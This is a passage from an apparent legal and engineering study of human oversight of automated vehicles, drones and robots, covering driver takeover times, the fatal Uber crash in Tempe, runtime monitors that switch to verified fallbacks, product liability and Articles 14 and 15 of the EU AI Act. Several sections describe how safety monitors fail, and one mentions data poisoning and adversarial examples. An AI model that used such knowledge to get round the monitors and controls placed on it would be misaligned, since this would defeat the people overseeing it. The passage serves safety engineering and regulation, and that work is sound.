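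Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed. In one experiment, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. A long takeover time can therefore reflect caution and does not prove that the driver was unable to act sooner.

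The average is a weak guide to safety. It is too short because many experiments left out drivers who never responded, and it doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers were, though they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean times also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), and warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how much take-over times vary in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Their 26 drivers used a simulator in which the car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h). The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and they were in no danger when the car prompted them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who had been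 reading were slower, and their times varied more. Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the full range of drivers, not just the mean or median.

This is sound advice for the planned end of a motorway journey, when a car can give plenty of notice. It does not show that some drivers need 25 seconds in an emergency. Drivers were told to take over only when they felt it was safe, so some of those who took a long time may have been sensibly waiting.

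More recent research has not produced a single safe figure either. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers needing much longer than the average. In the experiments they compared, the recommended time to give drivers was between 5 and 15 seconds, made up on average of 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself and a further 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre safely. Drivers may also treat a very long warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that cars adjust the warning time to the driver and the situation.

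Some cars on the road give far less notice than this. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), researchers tested two real vehicles in situations that their steering systems could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Almost no driver could respond that quickly, so only one who was already watching the road and had seen the problem coming could have kept the car in its lane.

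For a provider that has to set test thresholds under Article 9(8), the spread of users' response times matters more than the mean. A criterion that states what share of trained users must act before the harm occurs would be better than one based on the average time. If surgeons take two seconds on average to stop the blade, one in ten may still need six.

### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis took place in real cars. People in a simulator might react more slowly because they know they cannot get hurt, or faster because they know the researchers will test them.

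*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla on British motorways. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The slowest responses took 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 seconds on the road.

Real traffic may well make people quicker, but the two groups differed in other ways. Unlike the simulator drivers, the road drivers had taken extra training for insurance purposes, had used driver assistance before, and had a safety driver beside them. Eriksson and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the simulator and road times, but this is little evidence of validity. They sorted both sets from shortest to longest before comparing them, and almost any two sets correlate strongly after that.

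Professional test drivers respond faster still. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report of 272 events on public roads in which the company's test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond. These drivers were paid to watch for failures, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly somebody who has been reading for half an hour would respond.

### Control before understanding

Takeover time measures how soon a driver first acts, but drivers sometimes grab the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road.

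*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), describes a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76. Among heavily distracted drivers, 90 per cent had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet in position after 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 per cent to check the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers treated as a sign that drivers were aware of the situation. Looking in a mirror is only indirect evidence of awareness, but a driver who has not looked can hardly know whether the next lane is free.

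Research on real roads supports this. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, observed 30 Volvo employees on a public road in Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a hidden driver steered it from the back seat, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. When prompted to take over, participants had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel.

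The request drew participants' eyes away from the road. One second later, 8 per cent of their gaze was on the road ahead, down from 37 per cent at the moment of the request. Most looked at the instrument display, where a red bar showed the remaining time. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds after the request to return to the level of normal driving. The display may have caused part of this delay by giving drivers something to read when they needed to watch the road. A warning projected near their line of sight might work better.

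*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) reports that all 30 participants switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Every takeover succeeded by the usual measure, but some participants were in charge of a moving car for several seconds before they were watching the road as a driver normally would.

In a paper for a vehicle safety conference, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control after highly automated driving and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle completely.

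The table shows how far ahead a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to detect an obstacle if the driver started braking, at 7 m/s², after each of these times.

| What researchers measured | Time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average first action, mostly in simulators (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s | 191 m |
| Median takeover on a motorway (Eriksson and colleagues) | 3.08 s | 204 m |
| 90 per cent of distracted drivers have switched off the automation (UDV) | 8 s | 382 m |
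| Checks of mirror and speedometer (UDV) | 15 s | 635 m |
| Slowest unhurried takeover (University of Southampton) | 25.7 s | 1,021 m |

The last row overstates the distance needed in an emergency, because that driver was under no pressure. But even the distance in the first row exceeds the 150 metres in the example. A car that relies on its driver to deal with sudden obstacles at this speed must either detect them from much farther away or have a driver who never looks away from the road.

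### Attention when nothing happens

Most takeover experiments last an hour or less, and participants expect something to happen. A safety driver may work ordinary shifts for weeks before needing to take over.

Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, an effect psychologists call *vigilance decline*. The task was artificial, but as in watching a reliable machine, signals were rare and nothing else kept the observer busy. The effect occurs in motivated people too, so a company cannot solve it merely by choosing conscientious staff.

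Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people with a harder task, partly because vigilance declines. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor a system that rarely fails and take over when it does, usually in unusual conditions. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

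She also saw a problem that more training would not solve. If a computer makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check each one in real time and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable. Anyone who supervises a modern driving system is in this position. The supervisor can see that the car is drifting towards the kerb, but not that its software has misclassified a pedestrian as a signpost.

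Automation bias causes a different kind of error, because the person may have seen the evidence but given more weight to the machine's output. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the clinicians with the knee scans did, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Omission is the greater danger for the supervisor of a car or drone, because there is no alarm during normal operation either.

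In *Driver Visual Attention*, Pipkorn and colleagues found that participants looked at the road about 41 per cent of the time while the car drove itself and 75 per cent of the time while they drove. The longest glance away lasted about five minutes with automation and 3.6 seconds without. Participants were free to look away during automation because the researchers had told them that they were not responsible for the driving. A designer who permits people to look away should therefore assume that they will.

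Experts may behave differently. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, put eight professional driving assessors in a simulated Level 3 car in real Dutch traffic jams. The assessors generally kept watching the traffic, even though they were allowed to stop. This shows that experts can stay attentive on a short trip when they have to describe their thoughts aloud to a researcher, but it is weak evidence about commuters who have made many such trips.

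### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one employee in the driver's seat. It approached at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting.

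The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept tracking her over the next few seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, according to the preliminary findings reported by Fortune (2018).

According to the preliminary report on the fatal Uber crash, the self-driving system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but it did not brake. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to prevent erratic driving. The company expected the operator to intervene, but the report found that the system was not designed to alert her (TechRadar, *Here's what the initial report into the fatal Uber self-driving car crash*).

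The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg when its sensors detected her. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, so an operator who saw her at the same moment would have had about four seconds to start braking. When the operator looked up, the car was less than 20 metres away, and even an instant reaction could not have stopped it before it reached her.

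An attentive operator could therefore have intervened in time, but this one had spent the trip as a passive observer and was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called prolonged distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

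Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, so the operator was the last layer of protection. This design breaks Fink's rule that an overseer should never be the only protection against disaster. By the same rough calculation, full braking from 1.3 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to about 20 km/h, which pedestrians usually survive. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before impact.

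### Objections to relying on an overseer

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide that oversight. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". Because a person is nominally in charge, an agency can buy a system it would otherwise have rejected. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works.

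Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI working together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them worsened results when the AI was better than the people and improved results when it was not. If the pattern holds for vehicles, a human override could become less useful as driving software improves.

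I would not carry these findings over to the road without adjustment — they come mostly from decisions on paper or on screen.

It is hard to judge whether an algorithm has scored a benefit claim correctly, but most drivers recognise a person in the road at once. An override also differs from joint decision-making in that the person does nothing until something looks wrong. Green's central demand still applies despite these differences, so a company that relies on safety drivers should have evidence that they intervene in time. Uber did not adequately address the known risk that its operators would stop paying attention.

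In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* to describe who is blamed after a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker.

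The Tempe case partly fits Elish's description. Prosecutors charged the operator and found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had some control, since she could have watched the road, and the NTSB spread responsibility more widely than the criminal case did. Elish's argument is stronger when the human has no time to intervene. If a car requests a takeover half a second before it leaves its lane, blaming the driver for the result is indefensible.

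### What measurably helps

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures came from bad working conditions, which designers can improve. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much improvement is possible.

Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound than to a purely visual alert, and a vibration had the same effect, although each figure comes from five or fewer experiments. Drivers were also about one second faster the second time they took over, but both takeovers happened within the same experiment, so the result does not show that a training course still helps a year later.

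Limiting what the person may do while the car drives itself is about as effective. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29. A carmaker could therefore gain about a second by allowing films on a built-in screen but not on a phone. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though this estimate also rests on few experiments.

The evidence for driver monitoring, in which a camera checks where the driver is looking, is more mixed. Liang and colleagues found that gaze and posture are among the best-tested predictors of takeover time, so a car could use them to warn a distracted driver earlier. But Pipkorn and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues in which the car handed over control whenever the driver had looked away for 10 seconds. At the moment of handover, these drivers looked at the road 58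 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for drivers who received requests at fixed intervals. The system detected inattention correctly, but its response was to hand control to the inattentive driver. It would be safer for the car to keep driving and remind the driver to look up.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted an equation that roughly estimates the combined effect of these factors. For a Level 3 driver in an urgent situation with free hands, nothing else to look at, and a warning by both sound and vibration, it predicts a mean takeover time of about 1.6 seconds. That is almost exactly the time available in the motorway example, so a large share of drivers would still brake too late. For a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to watch the road throughout, the equation predicts about 1.2 seconds, but this assumes the driver is paying attention, which tends to decline over time.

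Better conditions can thus make human intervention dependable when people have perhaps 10 or 15 seconds to respond. They make success more likely with three or four seconds, but cannot make intervention dependable with one or two. A provider that claims otherwise for its product should have to prove it by testing ordinary users late in a long, uneventful shift.

### Who answers for a failed override

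The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it harder for a manufacturer to blame the nearest person. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under both, even a manufacturer that was not careless must compensate people for harm that its defective product causes.

The new directive states that software is a product, which was disputed under the old one, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from things within its control, such as a faulty update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

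Suppose a Level 3 car sold in 2027 gives its driver two seconds to take over, the driver takes four, and the car injures a cyclist. The manufacturer might argue that the driver was too slow. Under Article 13, however, the driver is a third party whose contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the cyclist. The cyclist still has to show that the car was defective, and a court would consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Given the research on takeover times, two seconds would be hard to defend for a driver who is allowed to look away. A warning in the manual would not help much because, according to a recital of the directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

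Proving a defect in a complex system is expensive, so the directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the car's logs. Under Article 10 of the directive, the court must presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a surgical robot has to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and no surgeon could use its stop function in time, the manufacturer might be in breach of the Act, and the court might also have to presume a defect. Article 14 does not apply to cars, so the claimant would have to point to a breach of vehicle law instead.

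The directive gives less protection to the person at the controls. A court can reduce or refuse compensation to an injured driver who was at fault. The directive generally doesn't cover hospitals and fleet operators that only use a product, so claims against them depend on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which would have rewarded companies for describing their systems as having a human in the loop.

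The directive also does not prevent a prosecutor from charging an operator, as happened after the crash in Tempe. It leaves national rules on recourse intact, so in some countries a manufacturer that has compensated the cyclist may be able to recover part of the money from the driver who reacted too late.

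## Limits and automatic monitors set in advance

A driver who has 1.6 seconds to brake for an obstacle will often brake too late. When people are too slow to override a machine, engineers and operators have to decide before it starts how it will respond. They can restrict it to conditions it can handle, add an automatic monitor that takes control from a failing system, and set its goals and specify when it should abandon them.

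### Staying inside the operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a system can work safely. Engineers have to build these limits into the machine, because stating them in the manual does not keep it within them. They have to turn each condition into something the machine can measure, prevent it from starting when a measurement is out of range, and have it keep measuring while it operates. They also have to decide in advance how it will respond when it approaches a limit.

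*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes how limits on a drone's altitude, speed and location can greatly reduce the risk it poses, and how software can check them throughout a flight. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues of an aviation standard they helped write, describes a German cargo drone with a geofence, or virtual boundary. If the drone crosses the boundary, the software ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

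A drone has to react well before any line it must not cross. At 20 metres per second, a drone that slows down at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the software and motors respond. Weather is harder to handle than location because it can change around the machine. A car cannot prevent fog, so in practice the rule has to be that it never continues *normal* driving outside its domain.

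Limits on operating conditions do not prevent errors when those conditions are met. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg on a dry road with street lighting, so a ban on driving in bad weather would not have kept the car off the road.

### How a runtime monitor takes over

A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it operates and switches to a safe fallback when the system crosses a limit. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha later summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity". It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller need not do the same job as the complex one.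 If a neural network drives a delivery robot through a crowd, the simple controller may only be able to bring the robot to the kerb.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this idea into requirements for drones. It clearly sets out what a monitor needs, though it is not a harmonised European standard.

The *inputs* are data about the machine's state, such as position, speed and heading, and in some designs the complex controller's proposed command. A separate component first discards impossible values and compares independent measurements, so that the monitor does not rely on a satellite position that jumps 30 metres while the speed sensor reads zero.

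The *switching condition* uses two boundaries. The outer one encloses the safe set, and if the machine leaves it, the arrangement has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor switches to the fallback. The two must be far enough apart for the system to detect the problem, switch and recover before the machine crosses the outer one.

The monitor selects one controller, and a switch passes only that controller's commands to the motors or control surfaces. The monitor may later return control to the complex controller if that controller's behaviour has become acceptable.

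It is not enough for the monitor to ask whether the machine is safe now. A car travelling at 130 km/h, 20 metres from a stationary lorry, has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor must check a smaller set, the *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can still keep the machine inside the safe set. The complex controller may therefore stay in charge only while

the state predicted for the end of the lookahead time lies in the recoverable set.

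If the prediction fails this test, the monitor switches at once, while the current state is still recoverable.

In the earlier motorway example, the car needed 93 metres to stop from 130 km/h on a dry road. If the monitor and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 11 metres, so the monitor must trigger at least 104 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor detects the obstacle at 150 metres, the main system has about 1.3 seconds to react before the monitor brakes. The trigger distance has to change with road conditions, because on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of deceleration, triggering at 104 metres would leave the car hitting the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

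F3269 also links the monitor to the operational design domain. The designer must identify the operating points at which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can also keep the machine safe, and must prevent use of the system anywhere else. For example, if a car can detect a failure in heavy rain but has no fallback that works there, the manufacturer should exclude heavy rain from the domain.

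### Switching too late

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested the switching rule on a small wheeled robot meant for delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path, as it would on a pavement. They calculated the recoverable states for different bends beforehand, which took about 100 minutes of computing for each version of the fallback controller. They injected faults into the main controller to see whether the monitor would switch to the fallback controller in time.

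In 4,000 simulated runs using the same simple motion model as the calculation, the robot never broke the limit, even though the monitor looked only 0.05 seconds ahead. That lookahead was far too short on the physical robot. The table shows the worst results from circular tracks with three curvatures.

| Lookahead | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
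| 0.50 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the model, but the model left out wheel slip and motor delays. A provider that offers only a mathematical proof of its switching rule has therefore not shown that the rule works on its machine. The monitor decided fast enough, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

Finally, Jäger and colleagues let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, steer the robot along an urban test track with a lookahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the monitor intervened about once per run. The result is encouraging, but we can learn little about rare failures from only three runs.

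### False alarms

A monitor that looks further ahead switches to the fallback earlier, and therefore more often when there is no need. The delivery robot's monitor had to estimate how sharply the path was bending. If it used only a few nearby points, noise in the data caused false alarms, but if it used many, it could underestimate a sharp bend and miss a real danger. On the physical robot, a sudden recalculation of the route also briefly triggered the fallback although nothing was wrong.

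False alarms can be dangerous, since a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. They also give companies a reason to turn the protection off, as Uber did with emergency braking before the crash in Tempe. F3269 recommends that designers set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent *chattering*, which is rapid switching between controllers. One remedy is to return control only when the machine is well inside the threshold, so a small fluctuation cannot trigger another switch.

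### The same blind spot

A monitor is of little use if the fault that misleads the main system misleads the monitor too. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, whose team includes Sha, prove this for a car with two obstacle detectors, one based on machine learning and a simpler one that acts as the monitor. If the simple detector is independent and works as verified, a missed obstacle in the learned detector cannot cause a collision within the limits of the guarantee. Now suppose both detectors rely on the same earlier processing stage. When that stage and the learned detector are both faulty, the probability of an unsafe result is

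*f*₁ × *f*₃,

where *f*₁ is the chance that the learned detector's fault reaches the car's planning software and *f*₃ is the chance that the fault in the shared stage corrupts the monitor. With values of 0.9 and 0.5, the result is 45 per cent, where the independent design guaranteed zero.

Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the learned system's lane detection because they treat it as independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other. The monitor can then brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane and only ease off the accelerator for one in the next lane, which reduces unnecessary braking. However, this definition of independence does not rule out a common source of error, and in their simulation one network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data. The guarantee holds only while lane detection is correct, and a common fault could make lane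 detection wrong at the same time as the obstacle detector fails.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) observes that it is also hard to specify what a monitor for machine learning should check. Nobody can write a short, verifiable rule that distinguishes a pedestrian from a signpost. The simple detector in *Synergistic Simplex* avoids this problem by checking only whether something solid is ahead. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, which would not affect a monitor of this kind. But the guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still and sensors work, so it would not have covered Herzberg, who was crossing the road. Extending such proofs to crossing pedestrians remains an open problem.

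### A fallback that is wrong for the situation

The predecessor of *Synergistic Simplex* could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping completely, which is right when a parked car is ahead but wrong on a level crossing. The cargo drone's response, ending the flight, is likewise suitable only when nobody is below, so its geofence and fallback need to be designed together.

Having several fallbacks helps only if the monitor chooses well among them. With a lookahead of 0.5 seconds, Jäger's robot broke the one-metre limit three times, all when it could use two fallback controllers, a cautious one and a faster one. Each time, the monitor had switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. With either controller alone, the robot had stayed within the limit. F3269 requires a priority scheme for multiple fallbacks and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. For vehicles,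 that ranking has to depend on location.

### What people decide beforehand

Operators can also make choices that do not follow from any general safety proof. A company running delivery robots might have them avoid a school street at closing time, arrive late rather than cross a crowded square, and wait at the kerb if they lose their connection.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *normative agenda* for a set of rules, limits, values and conditions for calling in a person. A person writes the agenda, the system acts within it, and the person then studies what happened and revises it. The paper draws on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. The faster a machine acts, the less a supervisor can achieve by monitoring and intervening, and the more oversight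 depends on planning, teaching and learning.

For Baum and Laux, setting limits in advance counts as anticipatory oversight only if someone can revise those limits later. In their view, a braking threshold that the factory sets once and nobody can change is just design. A fleet operator that can raise its robots' safety distance after a near miss still has a corrective role.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this can fail. The operator is responsible for the specification if they forget to include the school, and usually for inspection if nobody reads the logs. The provider would be responsible if the software could not represent a rule such as "avoid crowds", or if it represented the rule correctly but still let a robot drive into the crowd. Baum and colleagues also concede that written agendas and regular inspections can become theatre that creates an illusion of control.

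Some decisions can still wait for a person. Nannini and colleagues suggest that when a system holds an action for approval, it should continue with everything that does not depend on it. One robot could wait outside a chemical store while the rest of the fleet keeps working, which gives the company less reason to drop the approval requirement. How often a system should ask is still an unsolved problem, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically, but if the system rarely asks, the request may come after an irreversible step.

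### The override as a safety function

A machine with an automatic monitor still needs a human override, since a person may see a danger that no sensor measures. The override can fail like any other part of the machine, and engineers should analyse it in the same way.

A remote supervisor's stop command needs its own signal path. If it passes through the computer that runs the driving software, a crash of that computer disables both the software and the stop command. A separate receiver that acts directly on the brakes avoids this if it has its own power supply. The machine should also switch to its fallback when it loses the supervisor's signal, because the supervisor can then no longer stop it.

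A control's protection against accidental use has to match the consequences of triggering it by mistake. A warehouse robot's stop button should work at a single touch, since an unnecessary stop usually delays work by only a few minutes. A drone's "land now" control can also work at a single touch, but "cut the motors" needs a guard or a second action. Restarting should always take a deliberate step.

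People also need to know which controller is in command. F3269 prevents competing commands by requiring that exactly one controller command the machine at any moment, but the person has to be able to see which one it is. The display should show when the monitor has taken over, why, and what the machine will do next. Jäger's robot returned to its main controller automatically once it was close enough to the path. An automatic return would be a mistake after a human override. If someone has stopped a robot to help an injured colleague, it must not start moving again because its sensors detect no problem. Control should stay with the person until they give it back.

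The hardest question is how to handle a human command that would make things worse. F3269 allows a person to be either the fallback or the function being monitored, and its example of automatic ground-collision avoidance treats even a licensed pilot as an "unassured function". Only the monitor controls the switch, so a designer has to decide where the person's command enters. If the command goes through the monitor, a dangerous one can be blocked, but so can a correct one when the monitor's own sensors are wrong. In another example from the standard, described by Nagarajan and colleagues, the pilot can bypass the monitor and switch by disengaging a machine-learning autopilot or taking the yoke. This protects against a faulty monitor but not against a confused pilot.

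A workable rule would depend on what the command does. The machine should always accept a request to stop, but do so in a way that reaches a safe state, as the kidney robot does when it halts the blade and keeps the clamp closed. It should refuse a command to accelerate towards a detected person and show the reason. Because a false detection could otherwise trap a car on a railway line, the person giving the command also needs a deliberate way to override the refusal, such as holding down a button while the vehicle moves at walking pace.

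### Whether a monitor counts as human oversight

A provider could argue that an excellent monitor satisfies Article 14 because people designed it and chose its limits. No court has ruled on this argument.

On a strict reading, the argument fails because Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system while it is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene. Its framework treats automatic warning systems as optional support for the overseer. Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer is consistent with this reading. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also states firmly that a consent screen shown only before a software agent starts work is not enough.

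The *functional* reading relies on the built-in measures that Article 14(3) allows and on the constraints in recital 73 that a system cannot override. On this reading, if people are too slow to intervene, a measure that reduces the risk in time serves the purpose of Article 14 better than a person who can only watch. The argument is strong for emergency braking, where requiring a human would create an overseer in name only, who would take the blame.

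But the recital also expects the system to respond to its human operator, so a monitor that nobody can influence meets only half of what the recital describes. And if a monitor alone were enough, Article 14 would add little to the robustness duty in Article 15. The Act treats built-in measures as a means of achieving human oversight rather than a replacement for the human.

Recent work on anticipatory oversight supports a position between the two. Baum and colleagues argue that this oversight is compatible with Article 14 and connect it to the abilities in paragraph 4. For example, logs help people monitor the system, and automatic triggers alert them when they need to step in. But they present it as a complement to intervention during use, and leave open whether a system that falls short of their conditions would breach the Act. Their main example is an agent that handles a professor's emails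 and can wait for her reply after a trigger. When a car is about to hit a cyclist, a person has no time to respond, so the trigger has to start an automatic fallback first and involve a person afterwards.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for *bounded autonomy*, in which people set the goals and limits and a system acts freely within them. They read the Act as permitting fully automated operation. They consider it suitable where people are physically too slow, as in balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, if the design ensures safety, but they want a person to approve decisions with serious consequences before the system acts. These criteria conflict for emergency braking, which is both extremely urgent and potentially fatal. They do not test their conceptual proposal on a working system.

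Article 14 is best read as allowing a monitor to act when a person has too little time to react, as long as someone can still intervene when there is time. A surgical robot may rely on a force limit that stops the blade within milliseconds if the surgeon can also halt the operation, change the limit and take over. The robot would probably breach Article 14 if nobody could stop it from completing the cut, however good the force limit was. For cars and drones, the Commission only has to take Article 14 into account, so it could accept a monitor in place of a driver or pilot.

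## Fault tolerance and the duty of robustness

An automatic monitor can take over from a failing system only if the monitor's own sensors, computer and power supply still work. Article 15 of the AI Act covers this kind of reliability under accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It applies to each kind of machine by the same route as Article 14. It is much less specific than the engineering standards manufacturers already use, several of which limit how often a dangerous failure may occur. But engineers wrote those standards for parts that wear out and for software that people write line by line, and they suit neural networks poorly.

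### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the text, requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Suppose a surgical robot recognises tumour tissue correctly in 98 per cent of images when it is new, but in only 90 per cent after the hospital replaces its cameras. Even if 90 per cent would have been appropriate from the start, the robot has arguably not performed consistently.

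Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness "may" be achieved through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so redundancy is only one option. *Recital 75*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the accompanying explanation, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when something abnormal happens or the system leaves its set limits. A fail-operational machine, which must keep working after a fault, needs a backup instead.

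A provider can therefore comply without duplicating anything, but it cannot ignore redundancy. If a surgical robot has one position sensor per joint and a second would prevent a known injury at little cost, the robot is not "as resilient as possible". Article 8 ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the phrase is unlikely to have its literal meaning, which would require even a fourth and a fifth sensor because each adds a little resilience. In practice, a provider should have a good reason for leaving out a safeguard that comparable products have.

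Systems that continue to learn after sale must also control *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A surgical AI could learn from the tumour boundaries that surgeons accepted in earlier operations. If surgeons tend to accept whatever boundary the AI draws, it is trained on its own mistakes as if they were expert judgement. The provider could prevent this by training only on boundaries that a pathologist has confirmed.

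The cybersecurity paragraph lists attacks specific to AI, including *data poisoning* (tampering with training data) and *adversarial examples* (inputs designed to make a model err). Redundancy gives little protection if an attacker can reach every copy. Three networks trained on the same poisoned data may all fail to recognise the same altered road sign.

Article 15 sets no failure rate, so the maker of a surgical robot cannot tell from it whether the acceptable rate of dangerous failures is one in a thousand operations or one in a million. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions insufficiently specified, and expresses doubt about how much detail the coming standards will add. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency, goes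 further than the Act, with separate sections on backup plans and on models that degrade as they learn.

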